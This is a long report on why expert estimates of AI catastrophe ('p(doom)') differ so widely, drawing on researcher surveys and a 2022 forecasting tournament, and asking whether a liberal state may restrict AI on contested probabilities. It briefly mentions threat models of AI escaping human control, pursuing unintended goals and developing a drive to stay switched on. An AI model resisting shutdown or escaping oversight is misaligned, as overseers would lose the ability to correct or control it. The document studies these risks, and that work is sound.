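# Expert disagreement about the probability of AI catastrophe, and whether a liberal state may act on it

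## The spread of estimates and the question it raises for a liberal state

Researchers, forecasters and company executives have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. People informally call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the routes to disaster by cause. People might use AI to do deliberate harm, for instance by designing a new pathogen. An AI system might pursue goals that its makers did not intend. Or societies might come to depend on AI so heavily that they lose the power to govern themselves, even if no single system misbehaves.

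The estimates are very far apart. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of such a disaster by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Grey and Segerie list the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Other experts also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave answers from 0% to 100% to one survey question on the subject. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

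Some people who give high estimates want governments to slow or stop AI development. That would mean forbidding things that many others want to do. A liberal state treats freedom as the normal condition of its citizens, so it needs a good reason to forbid anything. The question is whether an estimate that competent people dispute this widely can be such a reason.

### What the numbers amount to in lives

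Small percentages are easier to picture when multiplied by the number of people alive, about 8 billion. Three of the four figures below are medians from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants were experts on the risks and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. The fourth figure is the top of the range that Grey and Segerie give for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

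| Probability | Whose estimate, and of what | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2030 | 8,000 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, extinction from AI by 2100 | about 30 million |
| 3% | AI experts, extinction from AI by 2100 | 240 million |
| 25% | Amodei, AI going very badly | 2 billion |

A forecaster who answers 3% thinks there is a 3% chance that nearly everyone dies and a 97% chance that nobody dies from this cause. The figure of 240 million deaths is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, rather than a prediction of how many people will die. The average lets people compare a risk with a known loss. For example, Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in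 expectation.

Suppose a restriction on AI would remove a tenth of the risk but cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. (Both numbers are invented.) At 3%, the restriction saves 24 million lives in expectation and is clearly worth imposing. At 0.38%, it saves 3 million and is still well worth imposing. At 0.0001%, it saves 800, and the state would be doing something terrible by imposing it. The choice of estimate can therefore decide the policy, at least for anyone who weighs harms against benefits.

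The first two rows of the table come from the same group of people, and much of the gap between them comes from the longer deadline. Amodei's figure includes outcomes in which people survive, so 2 billion is an upper limit.

Gaps like these are easier to state in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Estimates of 3% and 0.03% are less than three percentage points apart, but they differ by two orders of magnitude, so the higher one implies a hundred times as many expected deaths. Thorstad's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude. In discussing what a state may do with an estimate, this report calls it contested when competent and informed people still differ by an order of magnitude or more after discussing it.

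People without quantitative training tend to miss these differences. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimistic.

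### A probability with no frequency behind it

An insurer that gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year does so because about one in twenty similar drivers in its records had an accident in a year. Statisticians call those past cases the reference class. The insurer has some freedom in choosing it (drivers in the same city, or drivers of the same age with the same kind of car), but according to Narayanan and Kapoor the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurance company can tolerate.

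A p(doom), by contrast, is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, illustrates the idea with a coin that someone has flipped and slapped against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so a person who says it has a 50% probability of being heads is describing their own ignorance and showing that they are willing to bet on heads at even odds.

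Numbers of this sort are respectable. Philosophers who study knowledge use them to model states of opinion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes. Counting frequencies isn't free of problems either. Hájek (2006), in *Probability*, points out that frequency accounts have difficulty with single events and with the choice of reference class. But the rules for subjective probabilities are rather permissive. A person's probabilities must cohere, so that the chance of extinction and the chance of survival add up to 100%, and the person must revise them in a regular way when evidence arrives. Neither rule fixes the starting point, so one person can start at one in a million and another at 50%, and if little evidence comes in they will stay far apart.

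Scientists have come close to finding a frequency for extinction by asteroid. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no similar method works for AI. Humans have never gone extinct, and the substitutes that forecasters have tried, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, are not evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory does not provide a probability either. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such a machine. Forecasters are left with their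 own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess.

"Guess" is perhaps too strong, because a judgement can have better or worse support even when it doesn't rest on a count of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no event has a uniquely correct one. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but also belonged to familiar classes, such as failed negotiations.

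Still, the support seems weakest for catastrophic outcomes, where it matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers in between. The 272 participants gave broadly similar ratings of the harm to expect from AI but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about subjects with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about some that have one, such as cybercrime.

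These estimates cannot be checked in the usual way, by waiting to see what happens. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to make forecasters name a measurable event and a date, and then to wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that this is not wholly satisfactory when the event is the death of everyone. The bet on the coin fails too, because nobody could collect on a wager that humanity will end. Harford also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

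### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Part of the spread may come from people estimating different things. Extinction is the clearest outcome, but even here forecasters need a threshold. In the 2022 tournament, AI counted as having caused extinction if it reduced the human population below 5,000 by the stated year.

A catastrophe is a disaster on an enormous scale from which humanity could recover. Grey and Segerie use the word for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's people. In the tournament it meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, currently over 800 million people. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, cites a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster could call a catastrophe in that weaker sense likely and extinction nearly impossible without contradiction.

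Permanent disempowerment is the hardest of the three to define. People survive, perhaps in large numbers and even in comfort, but they lose control over their future and cannot regain it. Grey and Segerie class it, along with extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, as an existential risk, meaning one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. The survey question that Kauk quotes combines disempowerment with extinction in the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10% might be thinking almost entirely of disempowerment, in which case it would be a mistake to multiply that figure by 8 billion deaths.

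The estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whom Harford quotes, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Many others give no date.

Some forecasters assume that humanity will notice the danger and respond to it, while others estimate what would happen without a response. For a government, this may be the most important ambiguity in the estimates. If a forecaster arrives at 1% by assuming strict regulation, that estimate is no argument against strict regulation, just as a low death rate on a road where everyone keeps to the speed limit is no argument against the limit.

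### Why a liberal state carries the burden

The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave liberals their best-known rule about coercion, the harm principle. Under this principle, society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason.

The rule comes with a presumption in favour of freedom, which means that whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof. The entry on liberalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mill, and after him Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls, for this presumption. An older version of the entry, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, calls it the "Fundamental Liberal Principle".

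Restrictions on AI would limit several of the freedoms that liberals have guarded most closely. A cap on the size of new AI systems limits research, a ban on selling advanced chips limits trade, and a rule against releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, limits publication. In each case the state can identify the people who lose, and their loss is certain. Narayanan and Kapoor use the last case to ask whether a government could persuade those who benefit from openly released models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

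Extinction is clearly harm to others, so the harm principle does not put AI beyond the state's reach. But the principle by itself does not specify how probable the harm has to be. The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* allows that a sufficient probability of harm can rebut the presumption of liberty, and liberal states do restrict people over mere risks. They forbid drunk driving, for example, although most drunk drivers get home without hurting anybody. Officials can support that ban with a count of crashes, but for AI they can point only to what various people believe. If the sceptics are right, almost every developer the state stops would have harmed no one.

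Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that every p(doom) estimate is such a belief. One can object that estimates too unreliable to show that the danger is large are also too unreliable to show that it is small. They reply, in effect, that the presumption against limiting freedom requires people who call for restrictions to defend the high estimates they rely on.

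That reply has force, but it assumes that leaving AI unrestricted is safe while the argument continues, and it may not be. Grey and Segerie stress that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. The people at risk did not agree to the danger, and they too have a claim on the state, which exists in part to protect them from one another. Requiring proof that nobody could provide until the harm had happened would leave them without protection.

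### What the answer depends on

One has to know whether the disagreement is real before asking what the state may do about it. Differing definitions and deadlines might account for some of it, and the form of the question might account for more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. If experts' estimates shifted as easily, the spread would mainly reflect how hard it is to put a belief into numbers, and a government would face a much smaller dispute than it seems to.

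If the disagreement instead survives careful questioning, it matters whether evidence can settle it, because a state that expects an answer soon has reason to wait for it or to pay for the research. The early signs are discouraging. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially moved the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests one reason. It finds that the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the danger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster nearly certain, differ partly over what kinds of claim count as evidence. More encouragingly, Harford notes that people can observe and count smaller AI disasters, whether the losses are in money or in lives, and that these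 might reveal something about the larger ones.

If evidence cannot settle the disagreement in time, the state still has to choose a policy, since leaving AI alone is also a policy that harms some people. It might act on the experts' figure, the superforecasters' figure, or some average of the two. It might refuse to use any number that some reasonable citizens reject. Or it might look for measures that make sense whether the true figure is 3% or one in a million, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This last approach works only if those measures would be strong enough to matter if the higher figure were right.

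## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about the future of their field and how bad the outcome could be. The latest round with published results, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The widely varying answers that Kauk reports came from one question in this round.

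### The 2023 survey

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and emailed the 20,066 whose addresses it could find. About 15% of them took part. *FAQ* (Grace 2025), a reply to critics of the survey, reports that the invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and that participants received $50.

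Nearly all respondents answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high figures. Since the answers assume that such machines will exist, a respondent who doubts this would have a lower overall estimate of disaster than the figure they gave.

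Each participant also received, at random, one of three versions of the question Kauk quotes, about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome, others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it, and the rest for the probability that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years.

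| Subject of the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control over AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

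Researchers' answers on loss of control were only slightly more pessimistic than their other answers, although the median was twice as high. People tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half the group answers 10% or more. A difference of four percentage points in the share of researchers giving such answers was enough to double the median.

Still, respondents gave a higher probability to AI destroying or disempowering humanity through loss of control than to AI doing so in any way. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way it could happen (somebody could also use AI as a weapon). No individual made this mistake, since each person saw only one of the questions, and chance may explain part of the gap. Naming a mechanism may also make the outcome easier to imagine.

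Questions about timing produced a much larger inconsistency. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between 5% and 10%, or even between 5% and 2%.

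Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Participants disagreed about which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. A researcher can evidently put the chance of extinction at 5% and still want progress to continue, so we cannot infer from the estimates alone what researchers want governments to do.

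### How old the answers are

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both rounds, as it had been in 2016. AI has changed a great deal since October 2023, but researchers' estimates of the danger may not have risen with its abilities.

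Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The one newer result concerns policy rather than probability. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023 only 35% had preferred slower progress. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that researchers have become more cautious.

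### Other samples and other questions

Grace and colleagues also list earlier surveys by other teams, whose results do not agree very well. In 2019 one team offered the same five outcomes to people who had published at two of the same conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted took part. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Differences in sample and wording seem a more likely explanation than a real change of mind, which would require the median to have fallen after 2016 and then returned to exactly 5% by 2022.

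In 2022 another team asked natural language processing researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Most disagreed even though the question covered outcomes less severe than extinction, since nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, a majority gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%. The two groups may have held different opinions, but "plausible" is also vague, and a person who puts the chance at 3% could honestly answer either way.

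People who work on AI safety give far higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered a questionnaire before a conference on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers at large in 2023. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes, including nuclear war. One participant put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

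Low figures from this group would have been surprising, because people who think the danger negligible seldom make a career of preventing it or get invited to a conference about it. The same may be true of many fields, including the study of volcanoes, so this selection does not make the safety leaders wrong. But their agreement with one another adds little evidence that the risk is large, because the organisers would have found much the same agreement if it were small.

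### Worry without probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as though they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 the team surveyed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and used 4,260 of the responses. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

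Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In a separate question, 87% said that the benefits outweighed or matched the risks. The team also presented the finding to a wider audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where they answered that the survey suggests not.

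That conclusion goes further than the data. A person's greatest worry depends on how likely, near and familiar a harm is, as well as how bad it would be. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5% likely could sensibly write "misinformation". The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that researchers think this way. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of researchers who called it an extreme concern. In the same survey, the median probability given to extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or more.

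The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into two categories, which would be more than malicious use received. But not all of these answers were about catastrophe. One under "advanced AI" only called artificial general intelligence the most interesting worry. One could also merge other categories just as easily. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the various kinds of bad use together account for nearly 25%. So existential risk was not the main worry of most researchers however one counts, but "only 3%" understates how often they think about it.

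For a state deciding whether to restrict AI, the probability of catastrophe matters more than where researchers rank it among their worries. Governments guard against some dangers, such as a nuclear meltdown, that few citizens would name as their greatest worry. The London survey is better evidence of which harms researchers would want a government to deal with first than of whether it should restrict AI.

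### Two outlooks on AI

Neither survey explains why the researchers disagree. To find out, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how far they agreed with nine statements. They were about 10% of the 1,090 people Field had emailed. Most of those invited had published papers at a leading conference. The others included doctoral students, some of Field's professional contacts, and safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

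The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters also differed over how soon anyone should build artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

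Field also tested how well people knew AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with that term, 15% thought we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

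Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, these sceptics' low estimates should count for less, because they have never encountered the argument for danger. But the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity with the research can be explained equally well by people who already worry about AI choosing to read about AI safety and learning its terms. Similarly, people who can explain the doctrine of predestination are more likely than average to believe in it, whether or not it is true. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the argument for danger is correct, or that sceptics would accept it if they studied it.

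Two of Field's other results make the first reading harder to accept. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to attribute their concern to ignorance. Participants' opinions also hardly changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that stage, but one would expect a larger effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. The safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, may also account for some of the correlation, because they knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else.

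### The people who did not answer

In every survey described here, only a minority of the target population responded. This distorts the results if people's opinions affected whether they responded, which statisticians call non-response bias, but not if those who didn't respond think like those who did.

Nonresponse could, in principle, greatly distort survey results. About 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 AI Impacts survey responded, and 38% of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. They make up about 6% of everyone contacted. The true share would be 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but only evidence about the nonrespondents can narrow the range.

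Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics suspected the survey of bias, objecting to the framing of its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement increasingly concerned with AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Grace replies that funds for such work are easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants to attract people with no interest in the subject.

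Grace's other replies concern who took part. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample can have included. Some of the known bias lowered the survey's estimates of extinction risk, because people who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates and responded less often than average.

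The most persuasive of these replies concerns respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject and had discussed it a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Worry about AI can hardly have drawn them to the survey, so it cannot explain their estimate. But this reply relies on people who had barely considered the question, and the better the survey represents ordinary AI researchers, the less its figure reflects careful thought about extinction. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, but they may have studied the danger because they already believed in it.

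The London survey is more exposed to non-response than the AI Impacts survey, which had a much higher response rate. Grace puts the London rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are right, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people emailed started the survey (7.6%) and 4,260 responses entered the analysis (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly typical of AI researchers, and Field says the same of a much smaller sample.

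### From opinion to risk

A larger sample gives a more precise average of researchers' opinions, but it doesn't make those opinions more accurate. If all 20,066 researchers had replied, Grace and colleagues would know exactly what the field believed but would be hardly any closer to knowing the chance of extinction. They make a similar point about their timing forecasts, where the margin of error shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, even though their predictions had not converged.

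AI researchers' opinions about a risk are evidence to the extent that the researchers know something relevant. They know how current systems work and how quickly they have improved, which surely bears on what later systems could do. But whether humanity loses control of those systems also depends on how companies compete and how governments respond, and researchers learn little about either from a career in machine learning. Grace and colleagues describe their participants as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and note that specialists have often forecast poorly even in their own subjects.

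Grace claims only that the results refute the old assertion that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. This helps a government answer the charge that only a few eccentrics hold the fear, and it is a good reason to fund research into the danger. A ban is harder to justify with the 5% figure. A developer whom the state forbids to train a new model could fairly object that the figure comes from people who had mostly given the subject little thought, and that a change of wording might have altered it. If a government cited the 3.4% as proof of safety, everyone it left exposed to the danger could fairly make the same objection.

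The participants also answered alone. None had to defend an estimate to someone whose own was a hundred times lower, so the surveys cannot show how much of the disagreement would remain after they debated it.

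## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants who disagreed about the risk of extinction argued with one another and then forecast again. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The paper uses the results to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers.

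### From private forecasts to team debate

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains the design. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some of them three pages long, so that any disagreement would be about the same event. Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

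Each participant first made forecasts in private. The organisers then formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts, who discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next they merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two sides argued and revised again. Finally, each team read the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could make one last change. Participants explained their numbers in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates voted most useful.

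### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters once the answers were known. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* can expect a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, and any other report increases the expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)².

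That works well for ordinary probabilities. A person who believes 20% and reports 80% adds 0.36 to their expected penalty. But a person who believes 0.38% and reports 3% adds only 0.0007, so the Brier score would give forecasters very little reason to take care over the numbers in dispute here, even if somebody could pay them in 2100. (Some other rules punish such errors more heavily.)

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked against outcomes for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly. For the distant dates, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting other people's forecasts. Participants gave their own probability and then guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

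The method depends on forecasters trusting the group whose answers they are predicting. If you think superforecasters will get roughly the right answer, your best guess at their answer is also your best guess at the truth, so you have a reason to work hard on the question. Karger describes an experiment that tested this with 1,500 members of the public, on questions whose answers would soon be known. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both did better than the group without.

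This method works poorly when a participant does not trust the group. An expert who is convinced that superforecasters have overlooked the best argument for danger will earn the most by predicting their forecast, even though she thinks it is wrong. Karger accepts that the method needs more research. The institute's main figures are the participants' own forecasts, on which no money directly depended.

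Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that in the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that the best judges worry least, because the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were also no better than the experts at predicting experts. They scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may have known for years.

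Karger and colleagues found, in their 2025 article on the tournament, that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Most people probably assume that others think somewhat as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low estimates, the worried would lose more points than the sceptics by assuming this, whichever side was right about AI.

### What each group concluded

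Hadshar gives these medians for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered the questions about AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

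The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but the gap in percentage points is much smaller than for 2100 because both groups think extinction that soon is very unlikely.

Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction. This may be partly because some participants argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it could use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet. Participants also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether people would put it in charge of critical systems.

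The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. Karger reports that the two groups gave almost identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. For nuclear war, the experts on that subject gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%. The groups agreed only where scientists have something like a frequency to work from, which fits the view that much of the dispute about AI comes from the lack of a reference class.

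The results also depend on who took part. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which applicants counted as experts. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Some of the most worried experts may have been missing, though, because Karger suspects they were too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Sceptics may also have been under-represented, since three superforecasters declined because they thought there was no real danger to forecast.

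For these reasons Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two medians. Both groups could be too high or both too low. Their answers to short-run questions have not settled which group deserves more trust either, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, gave figures between those of the two groups. Hadshar, writing soon after the tournament, lists its estimates as 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. The extinction figure deserves less weight than the site's forecasts of ordinary events, because if extinction happened, no one would be left to penalize users who had put its probability too low.

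### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger says that the median forecast of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% by the end among AI experts, and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in percentage points, but the ratio shrank much less, from twelvefold to eightfold.

Even this change may overstate the effect of the debate. Karger notes that it is statistically significant by the usual test, but that the test assumes independent forecasts, and the participants had been talking to one another for months. News events may also have changed their forecasts. Many participants also left early. A reader of the announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen even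 if no one changed their mind.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, forgetting the details in the meantime, and having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another wished for live calls instead of comment threads. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some stall after experts cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and superforecasters dismissed it as one man's opinion. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised the forecast.

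Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasts did not converge because participants were looking for support for what they already believed. People who weighed the evidence impartially, they argue, should have moved closer together. The temptation to defend existing beliefs would be greatest on long-run questions, where forecasters need not fear the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Karger and colleagues note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

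That pattern also has an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Even impartial people might not converge in four months if they started far apart and had little decisive evidence to share. The smaller and more intensive exercise in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also produced little agreement, so better conditions for debate might not have helped much.

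### Disagreement within the groups

The difference between experts and superforecasters accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses 163 individual answers on extinction from AI by 2100. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. The paper gives the remaining answers as annual risks, which are equivalent to a median risk of about 1% over the whole period to 2100. The middle 90% of these answers range from roughly one in a million to 37%. The lowest is one in a hundred billion and the highest about 92%, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude.

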